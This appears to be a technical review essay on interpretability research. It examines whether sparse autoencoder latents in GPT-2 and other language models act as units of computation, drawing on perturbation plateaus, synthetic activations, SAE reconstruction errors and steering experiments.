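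In a comment on the July 2024 report, Lawrence had made a similar argument for learned robustness. A model that performs well has to give similar answers to similar inputs, so its output should be stable around real activations, whether or not it uses superposition. Nothing in training requires the same stability around activations that no text produces. Heimersheim agreed that the results couldn't show superposition, but replied that the argument doesn't explain how the model stays stable. When he perturbed the last layer instead of an early one, the difference between real and random directions disappeared, so the intermediate layers must contribute to that difference.

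Experiments with noise partly support the idea of a surface. In *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity*, Jing, Wu and colleagues (2026) added noise to activations in Llama 2 7B and followed it through the remaining layers. When the noise was 1% of the activation's size and was added at a middle or late layer, later layers usually shrank it and turned the activation back towards its original direction. Jing and colleagues attribute this to nonlinear parts of the network that return activations to the surface where the model normally operates.

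However, noise of the same size usually grew when it entered at an early layer, and noise a hundred times smaller grew wherever it entered. These results conflict with the simple idea that a model removes the smallest errors most thoroughly, whether feature by feature or by returning activations to a surface. They are consistent with the straight, rising curves in GPT-2 small, where even a small push has some effect on the last layer. The plateaus people describe may often be gentle slopes that later become steep.

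The poor plateaus of synthetic activations are easiest to explain if the model's stability depends on the whole activation. The recipes combine latents that may never occur together in text, so the result could easily lie off the surface formed by real activations, or outside any basin that contains them. If instead each SAE latent were a feature with its own threshold, a synthetic activation should have about as good a plateau as a real one, since its latents match the real one's in number and strength.

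The model could still be correcting activations feature by feature. An unusual combination of overlapping latents might interfere enough to leave some inactive features close to their thresholds, where a small push would switch them on. Or the features the model corrects might differ somewhat from those the SAE has learned.

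## What the results say about SAE latents as units of computation

Synthetic activations might have failed because the SAE's dictionary can't express any activation that GPT-2 processes like a real one. To check this, Giglemiani and colleagues repeated the sensitivity test, pushing a base activation towards SAE(T), the SAE's reconstruction of another real activation T from its active latents, rather than towards T itself.

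GPT-2 responded to rebuilt targets in almost the same way as to the originals. With fixed steps, the mean blowup came at step 41.5 for rebuilt targets and 41.1 for the originals, with a KS statistic of 0.02, well within what chance would produce. With scaled steps, the blowup came a little later for rebuilt targets (53.3% of the way, compared with 51.6% for the originals), and KS rose to 0.11, far below the 0.61 for random targets. Judging from these means, rebuilt targets were about 39 from the base and the originals about 40, so the shorter distance probably hid the delay in the fixed-step test.

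The dictionary can therefore express realistic activations, which is consistent with rebuilt activations keeping their plateaus. But neither result shows that GPT-2 uses the latents as separate units, since by a rough calculation a rebuilt activation is only a distance of about 4 from its original, while blowups occur at around 20. A similar worry applies to other sparse replacements for parts of a model. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this problem to sorting algorithms, which can produce the same sorted list by quite different steps.

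### From failed combinations to a claim about latents

One could argue from the plateau test to a conclusion about latents as follows:

1. If SAE latents were the variables GPT-2 computes with, and each could vary independently, GPT-2 would treat any small set of latents with plausible strengths as a valid activation.
2. GPT-2 does not treat the synthetic activations as valid, since their plateaus are much weaker than those of real ones.
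3. Therefore, SAE latents are not independent variables in GPT-2's computation.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the evidence for the second premise is reasonably good. The first premise is doubtful because training rewards a network only for handling the combinations that occur in text. A calendar program that crashes when someone enters 31 February might still store the day and the month as separate variables.

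Interference is another reason for doubt. A network could keep interference low among features that often occur together but allow much more among features that never do, so an unusual combination could cause too much interference even if the features are genuine.

However, GPT-2's latents don't fully match this picture. If the model kept co-occurring features separate, latents active in the same activation should be nearly orthogonal, but their average cosine similarity was 0.29. Some of this overlap may be common to the whole dictionary, which can't be checked because the paper gives no average for randomly drawn latents. The overlap could also mean that several latents active together are parts of one larger feature.

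Clarke found groups of this kind in GPT-2 small in *SAE Latent Co-occurrence*. Some latents fire together in clusters, and each cluster covers a small subspace with a recognisable meaning. One cluster appears to track the position within a URL. A latent from that cluster may be of little use to the model without the others, just as a longitude doesn't locate a town without a latitude. Yet most latents in the clusters were still interpretable individually, and the clusters were smaller and rarer in wider SAEs. Clarke therefore suggests that clustering is mainly a problem of small SAEs with coarse latents.

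Giglemiani and colleagues left for future work the question of which latents fire together in real text. A follow-up could build synthetic activations only from latents that do. If these activations had good plateaus, the original failure would have come from unfamiliar combinations, and the latents could still be GPT-2's variables. If they didn't, the case against the latents would be stronger.

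Co-occurrence can also cause an SAE to learn the wrong directions. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) reports experiments on artificial data where the true features are known. The SAE's latents clearly matched those features only when co-occurrence was below a critical threshold. These experiments used a special training algorithm, so the threshold may not carry over to GPT-2's SAEs. But they show how the argument's conclusion could be true even though its first premise is weak.

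The argument also has little bearing on small edits. The LASR team changed every latent, so they did not test the milder plateau prediction of Heimersheim and Mendel. One could test it by replacing one latent, then two, and so on, to see when the plateau fades. But each latent apart from the two strongest accounts for only about 2% of the total latent norm, so replacing one would barely move the activation. The activation would probably stay on its plateau whether or not GPT-2 used the latents in its computation. A fair test would compare each replacement with a random change of the same length.

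### What the SAE leaves out

If latents are the units of a model's computation, the part of an activation that they fail to reconstruct should matter little. But Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that replacing an activation in GPT-2 small with its SAE reconstruction changed the model's predictions much more than replacing it with a random point at the same distance from the original. This suggested that SAEs systematically miss something the model uses.

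Lee and Heimersheim reproduced Gurnee's result that SAE errors look unusually harmful compared with random directions, but found that it depends heavily on how those directions are chosen. Gurnee drew them evenly from the whole space. When Lee and Heimersheim instead used mixture directions made from random activations, SAE errors no longer looked unusually harmful. At layer 6, the errors had nearly the same effect as the mixture directions, but the match varied considerably between layers, and Lee and Heimersheim did not explain why.

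An error with an ordinary effect can still contain useful information. According to *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector. The predictable half may consist of features the SAE hasn't learned, and some of the rest may be error the SAE introduces.

A case study in Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, supports the idea that SAE errors carry information. *what is the functional role of sae errors*, a forum post from an AI Safety Camp project, examines how the model chooses a verb form after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate". It describes the computation as a circuit made of SAE latents and error terms. Removing the errors in the residual stream damaged the circuit much more than removing those in the attention and MLP outputs.

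One commenter suggested that the errors might matter only because reconstructions without them are unlike anything the model normally receives. But the team also found that inserting the errors from a prompt with a different subject pushed the model towards the other verb form, which suggests that the errors contain information about the prompt. The latents therefore seem to give an incomplete account of the computation for this task. This incompleteness probably explains little of the LASR results, because GPT-2 handled reconstructions at layer 1 so well.

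### How sensitive is GPT-2 to a single latent?

Lee and Heimersheim also pushed layer 6 activations along the directions of individual latents, choosing latents that fire on some text but were inactive in the text being tested. For every SAE they tested, these pushes changed GPT-2's predictions more than pushes in directions drawn uniformly at random. Against the more realistic baseline, the result depended on the type of SAE and on how many latents it typically uses per token. Pushes along a latent changed the predictions more for SAEs that use fewer latents.

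This dependence makes it hard to treat every latent as a unit the model already had. Two SAEs trained on the same layer can divide its activations differently, and the training settings partly determine how much each latent affects the output. An SAE that uses fewer latents may have to represent more with each one, which could explain the larger effect.

In this experiment, latents from end-to-end SAEs did not have a stronger effect than those from ordinary SAEs, even though end-to-end SAEs are trained to preserve the model's predictions and, in one variant, the activations in later layers. Lee and Heimersheim suspect that the directions of end-to-end latents are spread more evenly through the space, and that GPT-2 is less sensitive to such directions. A weak response to a latent might therefore reflect its general direction rather than its importance to the computation.

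The latents an SAE learns depend partly on the random seed used in training. In one comparison in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), about 35% of latents appeared in only one of nine SAEs trained with different seeds. The latents that fired most often tended to appear in all nine. Latents that fire often are therefore better candidates for real units of computation than those that fire rarely, though some latents found in only one SAE also fired often.

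### Single directions and blends

Sensitivity alone doesn't show that a latent is special, because a model could be just as sensitive to a blend of several latents. The exponent p from Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim addresses this. Suppose that a push of length 10 along either of two perpendicular directions is just enough to leave the plateau. Under their model, a push that goes x along one direction and y along the other leaves the plateau when

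(x/10)^p + (y/10)^p = 1

For an even blend, where x and y are equal, the total length required is 10 · 2^(1/2 − 1/p). If p is 2, this is 10, so only the size of the push matters. As p grows, the length approaches 14.1, where each component is 10. In that limit, each direction has its own threshold, and a push in one direction doesn't help the other cross. The actual experiments rotate the activation, and the sine of the angle takes the place of length.

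These are the mean exponents for Gemma-2-9B, with the length that an even blend would need in the example:

| Directions | Mean p | Length of an even blend |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 10.6 |
| 33 most active SAE latents | 2.28 | 10.4 |
| Differences between unrelated activations | 2.05 | 10.1 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 10.1 |
| Random | 2.03 | 10.1 |

Contrastive directions come from matched prompts that differ in one concept, and principal components are the directions in which activations vary most. The last three rows are controls. The model responds differently to SAE latents than to the controls, but the effect is small, since a blend of two latents needs to be only about 4% longer than a push along one.

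The small difference matters in theory because a model with p equal to 2 can't favour more directions than it has dimensions, and superposition requires many more features than dimensions. The measured values may understate the effect if SAE latents only approximate the true features. In a toy network with known features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found p values of 3 to 3.4 for the true directions. Tilting those directions until their cosine similarity with the originals was about 0.8 reduced p to between 2.3 and 2.6. They put little weight on the exact numbers because the network has only two layers and binary features.

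They also caution that a p above 2 is not enough to identify a feature. In preliminary experiments, a search for directions with the highest p found some that did not otherwise behave like features. The 33 latents were the most active in a dictionary of about 16,000, so the result may not hold for rarer ones.

This finding is compatible with the weak plateaus of synthetic activations, because a model could be especially sensitive to a latent's direction when it is added to a real activation and still depend on which latents occur together. The evidence therefore favours the modest view that common latents are directions that matter to the model's computation over the stronger view that they can be combined freely.

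### Properties of the data or of the model?

The usual measures of SAE quality can't be used to decide between these views, because SAEs can score well on them without capturing what a model has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) compares latents from trained and randomised networks, as Bricken and colleagues did, and finds that automated tests give them similar interpretability scores. One possible reason is that text has a sparse structure, which even an untrained network largely preserves.

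*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead restricts what the SAE can learn. In one version, each decoder direction is set at random and has to stay close to that direction throughout training. These SAEs explained as much of the variance in the activations as fully trained standard ReLU SAEs. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the directions a model uses.

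Perturbation tests have an advantage here because they depend on how the model responds. A restricted SAE of this kind could also serve as the control that the LASR sensitivity test lacked. If synthetic activations built from its nearly random directions caused blowups as early as the originals did, the learned latents would explain little of the result.

### Steering and ablation with latents

Researchers often test what a latent does by steering the model, which adds the latent's direction to the activations, or by ablating the latent, which sets its strength to zero. Either edit can produce a combination of latents that no text would produce. The LASR results give a reason to check whether a change in output comes from the latent's meaning or from an unnatural activation. They don't show that such edits fail, because steering or ablating one latent leaves the others in place.

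Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common interventions, including replacing activations with SAE reconstructions, move activations away from their natural distribution. Sometimes this is harmless because the difference doesn't affect later layers. In other cases, the intervention activates a pathway that natural inputs never activate.

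They illustrate the second possibility with a small network that separates inputs into two classes, A and B. Adding the average difference between the classes to a B activation makes the network classify it as A. But for one of the two B inputs, the entire score for A comes from a unit that no natural input of either class activates, so this apparent success reveals little about how the network normally recognises A. In an extended version of the network, the same edit also produces a third class, C, in some contexts, so testing in only one context could miss the problem.

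Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention moves activations from their natural distribution and testing the intervention in several contexts. For SAE latents, it would also help to compare each edit with one of the same length in another realistic direction. This comparison is especially important for ablation, because removing part of an activation tends to disturb GPT-2 more than adding to it, so a large effect from ablating a latent may partly reflect that general sensitivity.

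Some concepts may also need several directions to change together. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager et al., 2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The model's average activations for the seven possible answers form a ring. Moving an activation along a curve fitted to the ring took the model's answer through the days in order, while moving it in a straight line between two days cut across the ring and made the answer jump between days that are not neighbours. The experiment did not use SAEs, but turning a single latent up or down also moves an activation in a straight line, so it can't follow a ring like this.
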